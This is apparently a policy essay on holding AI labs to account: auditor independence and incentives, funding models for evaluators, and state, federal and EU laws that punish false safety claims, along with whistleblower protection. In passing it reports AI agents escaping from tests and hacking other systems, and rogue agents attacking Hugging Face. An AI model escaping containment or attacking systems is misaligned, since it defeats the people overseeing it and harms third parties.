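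The old system in Gujarat was worse than the lenient auditor. Even if every plant that auditors reported as breaking the particulate limit really did break it, the auditors still passed 52 of every 59 offenders, or about 88%. With *f* at 0.88, a pass would raise the hospital's confidence only from 80% to 81%. If a reform cut *f* by four-fifths, to about 0.18, a pass would raise the hospital's confidence from 80% to about 96%.

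A strict auditor's approval is weaker evidence if the lab can withhold unfavourable reports. Suppose the lab hires three strict auditors, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only a favourable report. A false claim has a 14% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.95³), so the hospital should be about 97% confident instead of 99%. With three lenient auditors, the chance rises to 78% and the hospital should be only about 84% confident. Favourable reports are therefore more informative when evaluators have the right to publish unfavourable ones.

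A hospital can be more confident after seeing two separate passes than after seeing one, provided no reports were withheld. Passes from two lenient auditors working independently would raise its confidence to about 96%. But the second pass would add much less if both auditors relied on the same table of figures from the lab, or both worried about offending the same donor.

These percentages are invented, except those from Gujarat. Nobody knows how often an AI evaluator passes a false claim, and finding out would require rechecks like those the Gujarat researchers carried out.

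### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Several proposals would stop labs from paying their auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An auditor would then lose little if one lab disliked her report. But if the forum also decided who received the money, labs could still favour lenient auditors as a group. Pooled funding would also do little to protect auditors' access to the labs. Anthropic, for example, can ask METR to leave even though METR takes no fees from it.

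The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something closer to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This would take the choice away from the lab, and steady funding might attract new firms to a field that badly needs them. The main weakness is that the fee scheme is opt-in, so a lab that expected to do badly could stay out. Assignment would also have to take account of expertise, and if a speciality had only two accredited firms, a lab could often predict its auditor even under a lottery.

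Government inspectors with a legal right to enter would solve the problem of access, since a lab could not revoke it. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can run difficult technical tests. But government inspectors would depend on politicians. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed American agencies to more partisan influence, so it prefers private auditors under federal supervision. Anthropic has set a target of December 15 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

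Labs could give auditors a stronger right to publish in their next contracts, without creating a new institution. Under the present terms, Anthropic both requests redactions and decides whether to allow them. A neutral person who had seen the full report could settle disputed redactions instead, and the contract could set a date after which the lab had to justify each redaction again. Fuller publication would also expose superficial investigations, regardless of who paid for them.

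## What happens when a statement is false

Auditors never check most of what a lab says. A customer may still have reason to believe it if the lab would lose a lot by lying, or if many employees would know about the lie and could report it.

Suppose a lab that scored 10 on a safety test considers announcing a 90. Let *G* be what it would gain from the false score, *q* the chance that the truth comes out and *F* the penalty if it does. A lab that cared only about money would lie if

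*G* > *q* × *F*

Suppose, as an invented example, that a false score would win a lab $20 million of business, and 30 employees know the real score. If each has a 2% chance of reporting the lie, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). The lab should then expect to lose money by lying if the penalty is above $44 million. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of reporting to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 14%, and the penalty has to exceed $143 million. Protecting employees therefore deters the lab about as much as tripling the penalty. Real employees don't decide independently, though, since a single dismissal can frighten all 30.

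### Who can act and what they must show

Several laws already punish false statements by AI labs. The table's information on American state laws comes from The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* and a legislative analysis for the California State Assembly.

| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Maximum penalty |
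|---|---|---|---|
| State consumer protection | State attorneys general | An unfair or deceptive practice, without proof that it harmed any particular consumer | Varies, $10,000 per violation in Florida |
| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and in good faith | $1 million per violation |
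| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, which includes giving the Commission misleading information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law on share offerings | Investors who bought the shares | A material error or omission in the offering document, even an honest one | The investors' losses, up to the offering price |

The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it.

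### The states' suits against OpenAI

In October 2026 Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable adults, but the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, Fortune, 2026). They argue that the company could have foreseen the danger from rogue agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

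OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said it was reviewing its "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. The company also says outside experts review its policies and the model's behavior (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). This is OpenAI's closest reported answer to the charge about testing.

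That charge may be hard to prove, because people can disagree about how much testing is adequate. The states would have a stronger case if they found a specific false statement, such as a company's claim to have run a test that its internal records show it never ran. Discovery might produce such records, as it produced Meta's email about LibGen.

If a Florida court found that a company had deceived 100,000 people and counted each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Florida sued OpenAI in June. PPC Land reports that the suit also names Sam Altman personally and includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. This is harder to prove than a deceptive practice because it generally requires showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

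### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law bans false statements about such risks, how a lab manages them, and whether the lab follows its framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

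Labs can use their system cards to publish the risk information that SB 53 requires. A false statement in a card about a model's ability to help with biological weapons could therefore lead to a penalty. A false promise to delete a customer's files would not break SB 53, because the promise has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Late amendments weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly analysis. With a $1 million maximum, the lab in the example above would profit from its $20 million lie even if it were certain to be caught, unless the attorney general could prove many separate violations.

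Someone also has to discover the lie. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, objects that the law gives California no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is more favorable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Labs know most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report treats the law as at an early stage, with open questions about which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.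 It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

California may soon go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 18 order in which Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on placing auditors inside labs. The governor's office announced its next steps on November 18. Another California law, SB 813, creates a class of government-approved auditors, but labs don't have to hire them. A lab that does can cite the audit in its defense if someone sues it over harm from its AI, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

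### Statements to the European Commission and to investors

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Under the AI Act, it can fine a lab solely for giving incorrect or incomplete answers to a formal request. For a lab with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The Act doesn't ban every false statement a lab makes to the public, so a lab's answers to the Commission deserve more weight than its blog posts.

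The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish the companies for these incidents.

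American securities law can make a company liable for false statements to investors. Fraud rules already covered Anthropic's private share sales, but an investor who sues for fraud generally has to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Anthropic took on a stricter duty when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Buyers can now sue over a material error in the offering document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The main offering raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. Buyers in that offering could recover roughly that total at most, and only if the error made the shares worthless.

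Anthropic went further in its amended filing of November 10 than in its public risk report in August, saying that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Liability gave the company a reason to be frank, but it might have said the same thing without it, because METR had published its own estimate five days earlier.

Investors' rights don't help most customers directly. A hospital that owns no shares can't sue under these rules, and a broken promise to delete one hospital's records might be too small to affect the share price.

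### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal system for checking AI labs. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duty |
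|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum, but it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

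The yearly audit could not catch a lab that faithfully followed a weak policy. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) in the bottom row are meant to catch such labs. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes how they would work.

1. An organisation applies to a new official in the Commerce Department with a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The official can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry.
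2. A very large lab chooses and hires a licensed IVO. It must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the lab at the same time. It has to describe any important limits on what the lab let it see.
4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.
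5. The government revokes the IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection. The IVO can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, but the lab did not carry it out.

The IVO would judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is difficult to apply to risks that have no agreed measure, such as loss of control.

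The bill would also ban a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying "a false impression", in the report it publishes with a model. The second phrase could cover statements that are true but misleading. As in California, reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million, but each day a violation continues counts separately. If a court decided that the violation continued for as long as the false statement stayed online, leaving it up for 100 days could cost a lab $100 million.

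In other respects the ban is narrower than California's. It applies only to that report, so it would not cover a false claim about catastrophic risk made in an interview. The government would also have to prove that the developer knew the claim was false. The bill would override state laws on the same subject, including SB 53, according to the summary. States could still use their general consumer-protection laws.

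In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and have a board committee review the results. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

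The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Even so, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, December 6).

A company that missed these deadlines would face no penalty under the accord. But if it told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, a state could sue it for deception. The accord may therefore matter most for the specific public statements it leads companies to make, because companies can be penalized under other laws if those statements are false.

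### Cost, capture and vaguer promises

Some in the industry object to the cost of mandatory checks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The July version would spare start-ups most of the expense. A company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would have to report on its models and serious incidents but would not need to hire an auditor.

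Capture, in which the companies under inspection come to influence the inspectors, is a more serious problem. Labs would choose and pay their IVOs, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors. The bill relies on the threat of revoking an IVO's license to prevent this. The threat would work well if false approvals often came to light, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient IVO could keep its license for years because nothing had gone wrong. The bill's summary doesn't mention rechecks like those in Gujarat, but it provides for a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent.

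Supporters think private organisations would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law and drawing on the industry's specialists. However, some of those specialists have ties to the labs.

Penalties can also lead labs to say less. SB 53 holds a lab to its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might replace "we will not release a model that fails this test" with "we will consider the results of this test". The new wording lowers the lab's risk of breaking the law, but nobody can check whether the lab has kept its promise. The exceptions for good faith reduce this pressure, though they also make lies harder to punish. A better remedy is to require labs to be specific. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum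 requirements for frameworks and would require labs to publish the results of their risk assessments.

### Protection for employees who report

An employee may know that a statement is false before a regulator suspects it. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, SB 53 protects all employees from retaliation if they report that their company is making false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or is otherwise breaking the law. Employees who handle critical safety incidents can also report a serious danger that breaks no rule. Large developers must give these employees a way to report problems internally and anonymously. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

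SB 53's whistleblower protection has several gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although a contractor who tests a model may learn as much as an employee. The law protects reports to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risk, so an engineer who finds that the company secretly keeps deleted chats would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

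Federal law might not fill these gaps. The June draft of the federal bill had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the summary of the July version lists none. The July version would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. Securities law also gives employees of listed companies such as Anthropic some protection if they report that the company is deceiving its shareholders.

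### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

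The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers and cited their handling of information. They disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong and whether their views on safety played a part. Both accounts could be partly right. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still reveal something the company has good reason to keep secret, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. An outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what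 the policy allowed and how OpenAI had treated others who did the same to choose between the accounts.

Most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't see that evidence either. If OpenAI's account is right, an employee who reports a false statement through the proper channels has little to fear. But an employee who isn't sure which account is right may still keep quiet.
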